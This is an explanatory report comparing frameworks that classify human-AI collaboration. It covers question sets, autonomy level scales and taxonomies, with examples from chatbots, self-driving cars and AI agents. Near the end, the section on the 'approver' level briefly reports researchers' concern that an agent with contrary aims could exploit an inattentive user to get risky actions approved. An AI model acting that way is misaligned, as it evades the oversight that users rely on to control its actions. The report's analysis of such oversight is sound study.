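# Frameworks for classifying human-AI collaboration by autonomy, responsibility and trust

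## What do these frameworks classify?

Frameworks for classifying human-AI collaboration describe how people and AI systems divide a task. Some are lists of questions, some are numbered scales, and some place a system on several dimensions. Researchers, standards bodies and regulators write them to distinguish divisions of work by who decides and acts, who is responsible for the result, how much the person should trust the AI system, and how serious a failure would be.

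The term "human-AI collaboration" covers both a customer asking an online shop's chatbot whether she can still return a coat and a driver on a motorway in a car that steers and brakes itself. *Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Fragiadakis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the core elements of collaboration with both customer-support chatbots and driver assistance. But a designer needs to know more than that a product involves collaboration to decide whether it needs an alarm. The customer can reread the answer or ring the shop, while the driver may have only a second or two to react. A lawmaker also needs to know who is at risk, since the customer is risking her own money, while a steering fault endangers people in other cars who never agreed to the risk. Partnership on AI's *Human-AI Collaboration Framework and Case Studies* (2019), a question set from a nonprofit that brings together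 companies, academics and civil society groups, opens with much the same contrast.

A framework is best thought of as classifying *arrangements*, where an arrangement is one way of dividing a task between particular people and a particular AI system in a particular setting. Researchers do not agree on terms for human-AI collaboration. Holter and El-Assady (2024), in *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration*, found researchers using terms such as "human-AI teaming" and "hybrid intelligence" interchangeably for dissimilar systems, while separate research communities discussed the same ideas under different names. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023), a literature review, found "handover", "hand-offs" and "partnership", as well as seven articles that used no term at all. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, still find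 no unified definition. Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, would drop the word "collaboration" and speak of tools instead, because he thinks it misleads and hides the human labour behind AI. He may well be right about the word, but someone must still decide what the tool may do and who is responsible when it is wrong, so these arrangements still need classifying.

### The basic terms

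*Autonomy* is how far a system's set-up lets it decide and act without a person's involvement. A car that holds its lane for an hour while the driver only watches has more autonomy than one that nudges the wheel when the driver drifts. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as something developers choose and distinguish it from capability. *Capability* is what a system is able to do, whether or not it has permission to do it. The language model behind the shop's chatbot may be able to look up an order, apply the returns policy and calculate the sum owed.

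Whether the chatbot may then pay the customer depends on its *authority*, the permission a person or system has to make a decision or carry out an action. A shop can let the chatbot explain the policy and leave the paying to staff, or it can let the chatbot do both, and the customer might see the same chat window either way. Shops can now buy software for the second option, such as the new customer-service software from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, covered in PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

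*Agency* is how much a person or system drives the decisions and actions in a task. A driver who picks the route, the lane and when to overtake keeps a good deal of agency even while the car steers. Definitions of agency vary more than those of the other terms. For Holter and El-Assady, it concerns who is in control and responsible for the decisions. Feng and colleagues mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which a system's tools can widen or narrow. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses the word for operational reach. If the shop connects its chatbot to the payment system but has an employee approve every refund, the chatbot gains agency in the last two senses, but the employee still holds most of it in the first sense. A rating of "high agency" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the rater used.

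*Responsibility* means having to answer for an outcome, morally or in law. A system can have a role in a task without being responsible for the outcome, as a Canadian refund dispute shows. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy ruled out claims after the trip. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada was responsible for the outcome, even though its chatbot had played a decisive role in it. PYMNTS's *Courts to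 Companies* (2026) reports that by mid-2026, courts, regulators and insurers were making businesses pay for policies that their chatbots had invented.

People often confuse trust with reliance. *Trust* is a person's willingness to depend on a system when something is at risk. *Reliance* is what the person does with the system's output or control, such as accepting, checking or overriding it. In the same dispute, Moffatt relied on the answer by buying two flights for $1,630.36, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal found that reliance reasonable. Trust and reliance usually occur together, but a driver who distrusts automated steering may still look away from the road when her phone rings. Another driver may trust the steering completely and keep both hands on the wheel because the car sounds an alarm otherwise.

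*Transparency* is what the system or its maker discloses: that it is an AI, what it is doing, how sure it is and why. A dashboard light that shows whether steering assistance is on provides a little transparency. The Air Canada chatbot's reply also provided some, by linking to a page with the correct policy. The link did not help the airline, because the airline could not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

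*Stakes* are how bad, how widespread and how hard to reverse the results of a failure would be. Moffatt lost a few hundred dollars and got them back, but a steering fault at motorway speed can kill, which is irreversible. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* adds that designers choose whether a person must approve an action, but whether anyone can reverse it depends on the action itself.

### Why the terms come apart

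*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework based on the gap between what an AI agent (a system that takes actions, often through software tools, to reach a goal) is able to do and what it has authority to do. The six authors, who all work for the oil company ExxonMobil, model this on the ordinary workplace, where someone fully able to do a job alone may still need approval first. Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which sets an upper limit on how much it may do. They then choose a level of permission at or below that limit, based on the potential impact, whether the agent's actions are reversible and who will be accountable. In the paper's worked case, a data engineering agent already in use rates high on capability, but the company deliberately holds it to a lower level of permission.

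Up to a point, a weaker system may also get more freedom if its scope is narrow enough. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs unsupervised in the background all day. It has high autonomy but very little agency in their sense. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to consult its user has high agency but low autonomy.

Capability and autonomy aren't entirely separate. In the ExxonMobil scheme, capability sets a ceiling on autonomy, because it would be foolish to give a system authority over work it cannot do. Below that ceiling, capability doesn't determine how much autonomy a system is given. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, finds that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. These can show what an agent could do if left alone, but they are a poor guide to how much autonomy people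 actually give it.

The party that does the work can also differ from the one that has the final say. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents at home and at work, participants often described letting the AI complete large parts of an activity while a person kept authority over the important decisions. A single automation level can't record the AI's share of the work separately from the person's authority.

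Responsibility probably differs most from the rest. Suppose the self-braking car mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and stops, and the car behind runs into it. The driver did not decide to brake and had no time to prevent it, but may still be held responsible, depending on the law. A system's autonomy doesn't determine the stakes either. A chatbot that pays refunds of up to $20 without supervision has a lot of autonomy but can do little damage each time, whereas an emergency brake may act for only half a second once a year, when someone's life may depend on it.

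### Question sets, level scales and taxonomies

A *question set* is a list of questions whose answers form a written description of an arrangement, not a score or level. Partnership on AI's set has 36 questions and prescribes no right answers. For the shop's chatbot, the answers might record that the two parties take turns, that the customer knows she is dealing with a machine, and that a failure could cost her the price of a coat. A question set suits a design team that can still change the product, or a researcher who wants to describe a case in full. It is much less useful to a regulator who needs to know which side of a line a product falls on.

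A *level scale* is a numbered series of classes, usually running from all-human to all-machine performance of a task. It produces a single number that is easy to mention in a meeting or write into a statute. Zheng and colleagues wanted few levels with plain meanings because legal and risk staff have to apply them alongside engineers, and they expected people to ignore anything too complicated. The drawback is that one number must represent several properties. The same researchers object that scales modeled on the driving levels tend to merge what a system can do with what it is allowed to do.

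A *taxonomy with several dimensions* places an arrangement on each dimension separately, which produces a profile. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a paper on design, uses just two dimensions, how much autonomy the AI has and how often it takes the initiative. They yield four scenarios, and the paper pairs each with a kind of task. Delegation, for instance, suits work that is well understood and self-contained. This taxonomy is small enough for a designer to remember. Holter and El-Assady drew 17 dimensions from the literature, revised them through interviews with nine researchers, and grouped the result under agency, interaction and adaptation. A profile of that size is mainly useful for research, where it can show how systems that share a name differ or reveal a dimension that no existing system uses.

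These forms overlap. Several of Partnership on AI's questions have graded answers (low, moderate, high), and the ExxonMobil framework amounts to two scales of levels side by side.

Level scales are the oldest form. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, and to later automation researchers who refined it. The engineering body SAE International published its levels of driving automation in 2014. Question sets written for AI followed in 2019, and researchers have produced a number of scales for AI agents since 2025.

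### The unit of classification

Each of these forms works well only once its users decide what they are classifying. A car may steer itself on the motorway and leave everything to the driver in town, so a single class for the whole car would be wrong for part of many trips. Users could instead classify a feature (steering assistance), a task (motorway driving) or a single action (one emergency stop), and each might get a different class. A chatbot also has no single level of autonomy as a product if it answers questions and pays small refunds on its own but passes large refunds to an employee.

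Published frameworks classify different units. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) classifies activities. The researchers recorded who owned each step of a service process in four cases and what triggered its allocation, and arrived at six modes of collaboration. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classifies each of 250,000 conversations on a five-step scale, from the AI handling the task alone to complete human involvement. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) assigns autonomy levels to participants, and the same participant may receive different levels depending on the task, the context and the rules of the collaboration.

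Feng and colleagues show most clearly that a model doesn't have a fixed level of autonomy. They describe how one agent would behave at each of their five levels, keeping its model, tools, working environment and the user's request (for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI) the same. At the lowest level, the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms. Two levels up, the agent plans and does the research, consulting the user as it goes. Calling a model "Level 3" therefore has no clear meaning. Even when the unit being classified is well chosen, its level may change. Scaraggi and colleagues treat autonomy as a continuum along which a system can move during use as conditions change.

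The frameworks also differ on whether the unit they classify includes the user. Holter and El-Assady left the type of user out of their taxonomy because it motivates design choices but does not describe the system. Partnership on AI included it, with questions about age, disability and previous experience of technology. If a twelve-year-old and an adult ask the same chatbot about a refund, the taxonomy gives one profile for both cases, while the question set gives two descriptions. The narrower unit may be enough for comparing interfaces, but it isn't enough for assessing stakes, because how much harm a wrong answer does depends a good deal on who acts on it.

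## How does a question set tell a chatbot from a self-driving car?

Partnership on AI published its Human-AI Collaboration Framework in September 2019 as a list of 36 questions, with seven case studies and a completed questionnaire for each. An expert group of about 30 people from technology companies, universities and civil society had worked on it since first meeting in November 2018. The members had different rules of thumb for how people and machines should work together, so they probably found it easier to agree on questions than on answers.

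The questions fall into four groups. Eleven concern the collaboration itself, such as what its goals are, whether the two sides act in parallel or take turns, and how much agency each has. Twelve describe the situation, including who else is involved, whether the person knows she is dealing with an AI, how serious a failure would be, and whether the parties trust each other. Nine cover the AI system, such as how predictable it is and whether it can express its confidence. The last four concern the person's age, disabilities, culture and experience with technology.

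The format of the answers varies by question. Some questions use a graded scale, which for agency is "none", "limited", "moderate", "high" and "full". Others offer a choice between two descriptions or take a yes or no, and many are open, such as the one about the collaboration's broader impacts. Partnership on AI prescribes no right answers, and it warns that "no two people may answer the questions uniformly" and that readers may disagree with the published answers.

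### Three sets of answers compared

Three of the seven cases are directly relevant to chatbots and cars. Claire Leibowicz of Partnership on AI wrote about virtual assistants such as Alexa and Siri, with a disclaimer that she doesn't use one. Yoonsuck Choe of Samsung wrote about mental health chatbots, using the example of Woebot, which applies techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. The case on autonomous vehicles is by In Kwon Choi, also of Samsung. Their answers describe the technology of 2019, when a virtual assistant matched a spoken request against sources such as Wikipedia and told jokes programmers had written in advance. The table condenses their answers to ten of the questions.

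| Question | Virtual assistant | Mental health chatbot | Autonomous vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Nature of the goals | Mainly knowledge; sometimes physical or motivational | Knowledge, emotional, motivational | Physical |
| 9. In parallel or in turns? | Turns | Turns | In parallel |
| 10. Who contributes more to decisions and actions? | Both: the person chooses what to ask, the machine how to interpret it | Both: the person supplies information, the system decides and acts | The AI leads; people can intervene |
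| 11. Agency of person and AI | Person full, AI moderate | Person full, AI unknown | Person moderate, AI high |
| 13. Physically or virtually co-located? | Physically, through a device in the room | Virtually | Physically |
| 14. Is the person likely aware of the AI? | Yes, though children may not realise | Yes | Yes |
| 16. How serious is a failure? | Moderate, depending on the situation | Moderate or high, depending on the user's expectations | High |
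| 23. Are both sides trusting and trustworthy? | Yes, if it answers the user's queries | Yes; both must trust each other | People must trust the vehicle to use it |
| 29. Can the AI communicate its confidence? | Not really | Perhaps; the user can ask "are you sure?" | Yes |
| 30. How does it communicate its decision process? | It can imply that it is unsure or looking something up | The user may ask for its reasons | By how it drives, or through sound, images or language |

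The clearest difference is in question 9. Both chatbots take turns with the user, who can hear an answer, doubt it and do nothing. The car and the person in it act at the same time, so a mistake can take effect while the person is still noticing it. They also differ on question 10, because in the car the AI leads and the person's role is to intervene. The goals differ too, although Leibowicz's answer already includes physical ones, since an assistant can change the heating or the lights. Connecting a chatbot to more devices would make its goals more like the car's.

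In these answers, the question about co-location separates the two chatbots from each other rather than both from the car. Leibowicz counts the speaker in the living room as physically present, just as Choi counts the car, and only the mental health chatbot is virtual. Bendert Zevenbergen of Princeton, who wrote a case on medical scanning, noted that a machine may be in the room while its processing happens elsewhere. None of the questions captures what makes the car special, which is that the person is inside it and goes wherever it goes.

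The agency ratings are "full" for both chatbot users and "moderate" for the person in the car, but part of that gap seems to come from the writers' different definitions of agency. Leibowicz gives the user full agency because she can shut the machine off or get rid of it. By that standard almost anyone has full agency over almost any product, and Choe's answer reads "Full (but isn't this always the case?)". Choi appears to have rated how much of the driving is left to the person. Philipp Michel of the University of Tokyo gave an artist using an AI drawing program only "limited" agency, even though she can close the program whenever she likes. The cases do differ in that a passenger at motorway speed can't leave at once, as a chatbot's user can, but readers have to work that out for themselves.

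Two questions outside the table separate the cases at least as well. On Question 12, which covers third parties, Choi lists pedestrians and other passengers, while Choe describes a consultation that is usually private, though a human therapist may sometimes join in. On Question 21, which covers who assesses the collaboration, the answers are the user for the assistant, a psychotherapist for the mental health chatbot, and vehicle companies and transit agencies for the car. A regulator would probably learn more from the answers to these two questions than from the agency ratings, because they show who is exposed to the risk and who can notice it.

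On some questions, the mental health chatbot is closer to the car than to the other chatbot. Question 26, for example, is whether the system waits passively or anticipates the next step, which is close to the "initiative" dimension in *Human-AI Collaboration*, the two-dimensional taxonomy. Leibowicz's assistant is passive and stays dormant until someone addresses it, while Choe's mental health chatbot and Choi's car are both proactive.

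### Questions that hardly separate the cases

All three writers say the person knows they are dealing with an AI. They also agree that the person's goals and the system's goals are aligned, though Choi adds the large condition that the vehicle is safe. Amber Story of the American Psychological Association, who wrote a case on tutoring systems, wasn't sure what the AI's goals would be, which may be the best answer given to that question. Because all three writers gave the same answer about awareness, that question doesn't distinguish a chatbot from a self-driving car, but it would distinguish an openly artificial chatbot from one that poses as a human employee.

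The trust question has a more serious defect because it combines four questions: whether the person is trusting, whether the person is trustworthy, and the same two things about the AI. Story was the only writer who separated them. She thought a student would probably trust the tutoring system but might not be trustworthy, since students sometimes try to trick it. Choi answered that people must trust the vehicle in order to use it, which doesn't settle whether they do. His description of the case cites a 2018 American Automobile Association survey in which about 73% of Americans distrusted autonomous vehicles, but his answers omit this figure.

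His answer also conflicts with a companion publication from the same month, Partnership on AI's *Human-AI Collaboration Key Insights from a Multidisciplinary Review of Trust Literature* (2019), which calls the link between trust and adoption "tenuous at best" because people often use technologies they don't trust. The reviewers also criticise the literature for assuming that more trust is always better and for neglecting the value of distrust. A yes-or-no question about whether both sides trust each other encourages the same assumption, since "yes" looks like the good answer.

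Transparency does separate the cases, but in an unexpected direction. According to the published answers, the car can communicate its confidence and the virtual assistant mostly can't. Choe answers "perhaps" for the mental health chatbot because the user can ask whether it is sure. The chatbot's reply may or may not reflect how likely its first answer was to be right.

### How serious the failures are

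Both chatbot cases have a rating above "low" for the consequences of failure. Leibowicz chose "moderate", giving the example of an assistant that tells someone the wrong time for a flight or an important appointment. Under a later question, she recalls a controversy over Siri failing to tell users where the nearest abortion clinic was, which she thought could have grave consequences for women in need. Choe chose "moderate or high", depending on what the user expected. Someone who expected a great deal from a mental health chatbot and didn't get it might become more ill. The stakes therefore depend partly on the user's trust, so a chatbot that one person uses as a pastime could be dangerous for another.

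The car is rated "high", which overlaps with the top of Choe's range, so these answers don't support a simple division into harmless chatbots and dangerous cars. The framework's introduction gives that impression by contrasting one person using AI on a consumer website with a group sitting in an autonomous vehicle, but Partnership on AI claims there only that the two need different features and responses. None of the seven cases is about a consumer website.

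### The four cases in between

Two of the remaining cases combine turn-taking with modest stakes. Michel's drawing program, which continues a sketch the user has begun, is the only system whose failures are rated simply "low". Story rates a tutoring system's failures "low to moderate".

Zevenbergen's case breaks that pattern. An AI system builds a magnetic resonance image from a fraction of the usual data, which shortens the patient's time in the scanner, and a doctor then interprets the image. Zevenbergen gives the doctor full agency, while noting that this is arguable, and the system only collects and analyses data. The doctor looks at a screen and has time to think. On most of these points the arrangement is much more like a chatbot than a self-driving car, but Zevenbergen rates the consequences of failure as potentially high because the system might leave out a tumour. Someone who knew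 only that a person was in charge and reading from a screen would badly underestimate the stakes.

The same case shows how loosely the writers used the categories. Zevenbergen classifies the work as concurrent but then explains that the system probably has to finish before the doctor can start, which would make it sequential. He also points out that he chose to describe the doctor's interaction with the system, though someone else might have described the patient's. That choice matters a great deal because the patient has the tumour but is not the one using the system.

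Lama Nachman of Intel contributed the most complicated case, on systems that help people with motor neuron disease communicate. The design she describes would listen to a conversation and suggest whole replies for the user to choose from. She finds it hard to say who contributes more, because the AI supplies more of the letters and the person more of the ideas. Stephen Hawking, whose system had word prediction, needed to type less than 10% of the characters in his text, but the ideas were still his. The person's agency is equally hard to rate. Users can always type their own words, so in principle they have full agency, but typing is so slow for them that in practice they have less.

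Nachman rates the consequences of failure as moderate because the user can return to direct typing, which is slower and less spontaneous but still lets her communicate. The rating therefore depends on what the user can fall back on when the system fails. The question about awareness is harder to answer in this case. The user knows that an AI is suggesting replies, but the person she is talking to may not, even though the system records and analyses that person's speech. Nachman sensibly doesn't answer with a single "yes", which would hide this difference.

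### What the questions leave out

Partnership on AI opens its framework by naming "responsibility for specific decisions" among the issues that call for a better understanding of collaboration, but none of the 36 questions is about who must answer for a failure. The nearest ones concern who contributes more to a decision, how much agency each side has and who assesses the result. A team at Air Canada could have completed the questionnaire for its chatbot without recording that the airline would have to pay for a wrong answer. A software engineer quoted in the introduction expected the list to show "where I am responsible" for making a tool useful and safe. That describes a designer's duty of care before release, which is worth having but doesn't establish whom a passenger can sue.

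The set also lacks questions about how long the person has to react and who must take over when the system fails. This may be the most important omission for telling a car from a chatbot. Nachman mentioned the fallback unprompted in her answer about consequences. Choi answered only "high", so a designer has to guess whether a warning sound would help.

His case also uses one set of answers for two roles. He defines the human as the passenger, "who could serve as the driver, depending on the level of autonomy". A driver who supervises automated steering has a job to do and can take the wheel, while a passenger in a car that needs no driver may have nothing to do. "Moderate" agency is roughly an average of the two and describes neither. Even the question about age needed two answers, since passengers can be any age and drivers will probably be over 16. An easy fix is to give a separate set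 of answers for each role and each level of driving automation.

Finally, the framework has no scoring rule. A "high" on consequences or a "no" on communicating confidence leads to no set conclusion, and a team has no way to combine its 36 answers into a verdict. Each case also has only one set of answers, so no one can tell how much a second writer's answers would have differed. There is some reason to expect a sizeable difference, since two people who sorted the articles for the Partnership on AI trust review picked the same main theme for only 48% of them.

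Partnership on AI has a good reply to part of this criticism. It calls the questions "provocations" and intends them to produce hedged answers and arguments within a team. On this view a score might well do harm, because a team could aim for the right number and stop arguing. But the reply doesn't defend ambiguous wording nearly as well. If two engineers mean different things by "agency", they can argue for an hour without learning anything about the car. The reply also doesn't justify leaving out a question about responsibility, which would surely provoke more thought than most of the 36 questions included.

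### Newer question sets

Several later question sets together fill these gaps, though none fills all of them alone. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) addresses the problem of the driver and the passenger. It defines an intended use as who will use the system, for what purpose and where, which is very close to what this report calls an arrangement. A team must repeat a section of the form for each intended use, listing the possible benefits and harms for every stakeholder. For a car, the driver, the passenger and the pedestrian would each get a separate entry.

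The template also requires the team to name who will oversee and control the system during and after deployment, and what each of those people must do. The team then picks one of five roles for people. These range from dealing with problems only when the system raises an alert to approving every action before it happens, as when a shop's employee signs off each refund. The roles in between cover taking over work from the system and stopping an action before it takes effect. All of Microsoft's examples for this question involve software that generates keywords from text. None of the five roles quite fits a driver who supervises the steering from moment to moment, because she can't review each movement of the wheel before the car makes it. Partnership on AI's question about whether people and the system act in parallel or in turns would cover this kind of supervision.

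Microsoft's criteria for judging stakes can put a chatbot in the same group as a self-driving car. One of its three triggers for a "sensitive use" is a risk of significant physical or psychological injury. A self-driving car would meet it, and so would a mental health chatbot, but a shop's returns chatbot probably wouldn't.

The US Defense Department has gone furthest in asking who is responsible. The *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), from its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), includes a *Responsibility Flows Questionnaire*. Most of its questions begin with "who", such as who addresses errors, who decides to return to an earlier version, who decides to deactivate the system, and who monitors whether the users' own abilities are getting worse. For changes made during development, the team must also consider whether the person in charge has the authority to order a correction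 and enough access to see what is happening. This is an improvement because it exposes cases in which someone is responsible on paper but has no power to act. The toolkit also includes a question on whether the team has clearly divided responsibilities between system and human, "including areas of overlap". "Responsibilities" here must mean tasks, since a system can't be held accountable.

The same ambiguity appears in *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures* (2025), a framework for dividing work between human designers and AI agents. It rates the designer's and the agent's responsibility separately. In one example, an agent sorts a designer's collected notes into groups, and the framework rates the agent's responsibility as high and the designer's as moderate. In another, it rates the agent's responsibility as high because the agent must record a client conversation correctly.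 These ratings describe how much depends on each party doing its part well. That is useful to know, but if the agent records the client's wishes incorrectly, the client will complain to the designer. A question about responsibility therefore has to ask which person or organisation will answer for the result.

A large number of questions doesn't guarantee this either. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024), a tool for assessing the risks of AI systems, has 57 questions under accountability. Of these, 22 come from an international standard on managing AI and 11 deal with monitoring and reviewing what the system does. Only three concern whether anyone has clearly assigned accountability and set up processes to support it. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and Chan, 2026) is stricter. It defines AI augmentation by six conditions, which include meaningful human control, accountability and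 recovery, and applies them to a whole workflow instead of a single task. By that definition, an arrangement in which nobody answers for mistakes may be useful, but it isn't augmentation.

The best example of a scored question set is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which federal departments must complete for systems that make or support administrative decisions. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk questions cover who in the department is accountable for the system, how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. If a project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the department deducts 15% from the project's risk score. The result, as a percentage, places the project in one of four impact levels. Higher levels have stricter requirements, such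 as those for peer review and human involvement.

Suppose a project has 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III (high impact). With 62 mitigation points it passes the 80% mark, its score drops to 45%, and it moves down to Level II (moderate impact). With 61 points it stays at Level III. A department that disagrees with the outcome can at least see exactly which answers produced it, which isn't possible with Partnership on AI's list. But the weights are debatable. Questions about data can add up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 available for the system's impact on people and the environment.

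A more worrying problem is that departments are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. For a risk question, this means that not knowing about a danger makes the project look safer. The unscored format is better here. When Zevenbergen didn't know whether doctors had to consent to using the scanning system, he wrote "Unsure", so any reader can see that the matter is still open. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat does reduce the problem by having departments complete the assessment again before the system goes into use.

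Partnership on AI's later work has moved away from open questions. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from September 2025, uses three factors to decide how closely automated monitoring should follow an agent: the stakes of its actions, whether they are reversible, and its "affordances", such as a lasting memory or a free choice of tools. The report's examples class financial transactions as irreversible and scheduling as low-stakes, which would separate a chatbot that pays refunds from one that books appointments. On the 2019 questionnaire, both might well have the same answers for turn-taking, location and agency. The high-stakes examples also include agents that can "trigger legal liability through communications or representations", as Air Canada's chatbot did just by answering a question. Partnership on AI ties oversight to the same three factors in other recommendations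 on agents.

The organisation has also returned to one of its original cases, the mental health chatbot. *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health* (Leibowicz and Saltz, 2026) describes people turning to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support. In 2019, Leibowicz's virtual assistant and Choe's mental health chatbot were different products, each with its own answers to the questions. Now one product can be both, sometimes within a single conversation, and its maker can't know in advance which answers will apply.

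Partnership on AI is preparing guidance on how general-purpose chatbots should respond to people in a mental health crisis. The guidance is part of *AI & Human Connection*, a programme that the organisation describes as extending its 2019 work. Partnership on AI plans to release versions from late 2026, invite public comment and publish a final text in 2027. For this case at least, it will prescribe answers, by setting out how companies should and should not design these chatbots.

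## How do autonomy scales divide the work?

A level scale records far less than a question set, but it puts arrangements in order. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew up the best-known scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, for vehicles and mechanical arms that people control from a distance. Steering an arm by hand was tedious and error-prone, but nobody could yet build a robot that would do the work alone, so the two MIT researchers wanted something in between.

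Their compromise was *supervisory control*, in which a person hands a task to the machine and watches over it. With one system from the same laboratory, an operator could program an arm to unscrew a nut and put it in a box, start the routine with a single button, and take back control by pulling the control stick. Sheridan and Verplank distinguished ten ways of dividing a decision between person and computer. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces the short version that later researchers usually cite, which the table paraphrases.

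| Level | The computer's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses from those and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion after approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Carries out its choice after a short delay | Can veto it in time |
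| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns what happened |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | May never find out |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | None |

These steps change different things. From level 2 to level 4, the computer offers fewer and fewer options. Levels 5 and 6 concern permission. If the person does nothing, the computer waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards. If a company moves a system from level 7 to level 9, the system does no more work, but the staff may not hear what it did.

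The original ten-level scale was more careful than the short version. According to Johnson and colleagues, it ran to three pages, listed the person's and the computer's functions in separate columns, and had a title that limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". One such step might be closing the arm's grip on the nut. Later researchers dropped that limit and applied the ten levels to whole jobs.

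### Advising and acting

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens kept the levels but applied them separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. They wanted an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They argued that this choice matters because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

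Suppose a clerk at the online shop uses an assistant for customer email, and a customer writes for the third time that her coat arrived torn. The assistant acquires information by fetching the message, the two earlier ones and the order record. It analyses that information by working out that the coat is still within the returns period and that the customer is angry. The decision is whether to offer a refund, send a replacement or ask for a photograph, and the action is sending the reply.

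One product gathers and analyses everything by itself and suggests one reply, which the clerk copies into her own email program and sends if she likes it. Reasonable ratings on the ten levels might be 8 for acquiring, 8 for analysing, 4 for deciding and 1 for acting. Another product, a crude automatic responder, reads only the subject line, looks for words such as "torn" or "late", picks a standard reply and sends it without anyone's approval. Its ratings, in the same order, might be 2, 3, 8 and 8.

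Each product's ratings add up to 21, for an average of 5.25. Averaging ranks is dubious, but anyone who assigns a whole product a single level is informally doing something similar. But the first product can only advise, so if its draft is wrong, the clerk loses a minute deleting it. The second can promise a refund in the shop's name, and Air Canada's experience suggests that the shop may then have to pay it.

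Classifications of real products have the same problem. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* ranks six modes of customer service by how much autonomy the AI has. In the lowest mode, the AI only supplies information to an employee, and the example is Microsoft's Copilot for customer service. In the next mode, the AI proposes a complete reply for an employee to approve, and the example is Salesforce's Service Replies. But the paper also mentions that Copilot can draft a reply for an employee to review and send, which is what Service Replies does. The two drafting features would get almost identical ratings on the four functions.

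One weakness of the four-function model is that the functions affect one another. Johnson and colleagues ask whether gathering the options is a lesser role than choosing between them, if whoever gathers them can leave some out and whoever chooses has no other way to learn about them. If the email assistant leaves out the customer's two earlier complaints, the clerk still makes the decision, but she will probably make a different one. A machine rated low for deciding may therefore still have considerable influence on the decision.

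### Levels defined by the user's role

Scales for AI agents have to cover work that takes many steps and may last hours. Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role.

| Level and role | What the user controls | When the agent stops to ask | Examples as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The plan and every decision that depends on preferences | It acts only on request, and needs approval for anything it proposes | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
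| 2. Collaborator | A shared plan; the user can edit the agent's work or take it over | Often, to report progress, discuss obstacles or hand over a task | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3. Consultant | The direction of the work, through feedback and requests for changes | When it needs the user's expertise or preferences, or gets stuck | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
| 4. Approver | Which actions need approval, and whether to give it | Only when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action | Devin, SWE-agent |
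| 5. Observer | An emergency off switch | Never | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

(OpenAI's product called Operator is at the collaborator level, which is unlucky but not a mistake in the table.)

Levels 2 and 3 differ in whether the user can take over the work. At level 2, a collaborator who sees the agent inventing references can finish the job herself. At level 3, a consultant can pause the agent and tell it what to change, but she may be unable to do the work herself. The agent's questions are narrower at level 4 than at level 3. In the running example, where the agent writes a report on the economic impact of generative AI, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent chooses a format and asks her to confirm it. At level 5, the user can read a log of the agent's actions but can influence it only by shutting it off.

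Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for high-stakes work that needs a lot of expertise, and level 4 for work with many small decisions that do little harm if wrong. They are wary of level 5 because small errors can build up over many steps without anyone correcting them. They would consider it where the agent works in a closed environment, or where the material is so complex that a person's involvement makes the result worse.

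Level 4 seems the hardest to get right. The user has little to do until a request for approval arrives, so she may approve it without much thought. Feng and colleagues also worry that an agent with aims contrary to hers could exploit her inattention to get risky actions approved. The agent may also have to judge which actions are consequential enough to ask about. If it doesn't recognise a refund as consequential, it won't ask the user about it, however careful she is.

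### Is autonomy really separate from capability?

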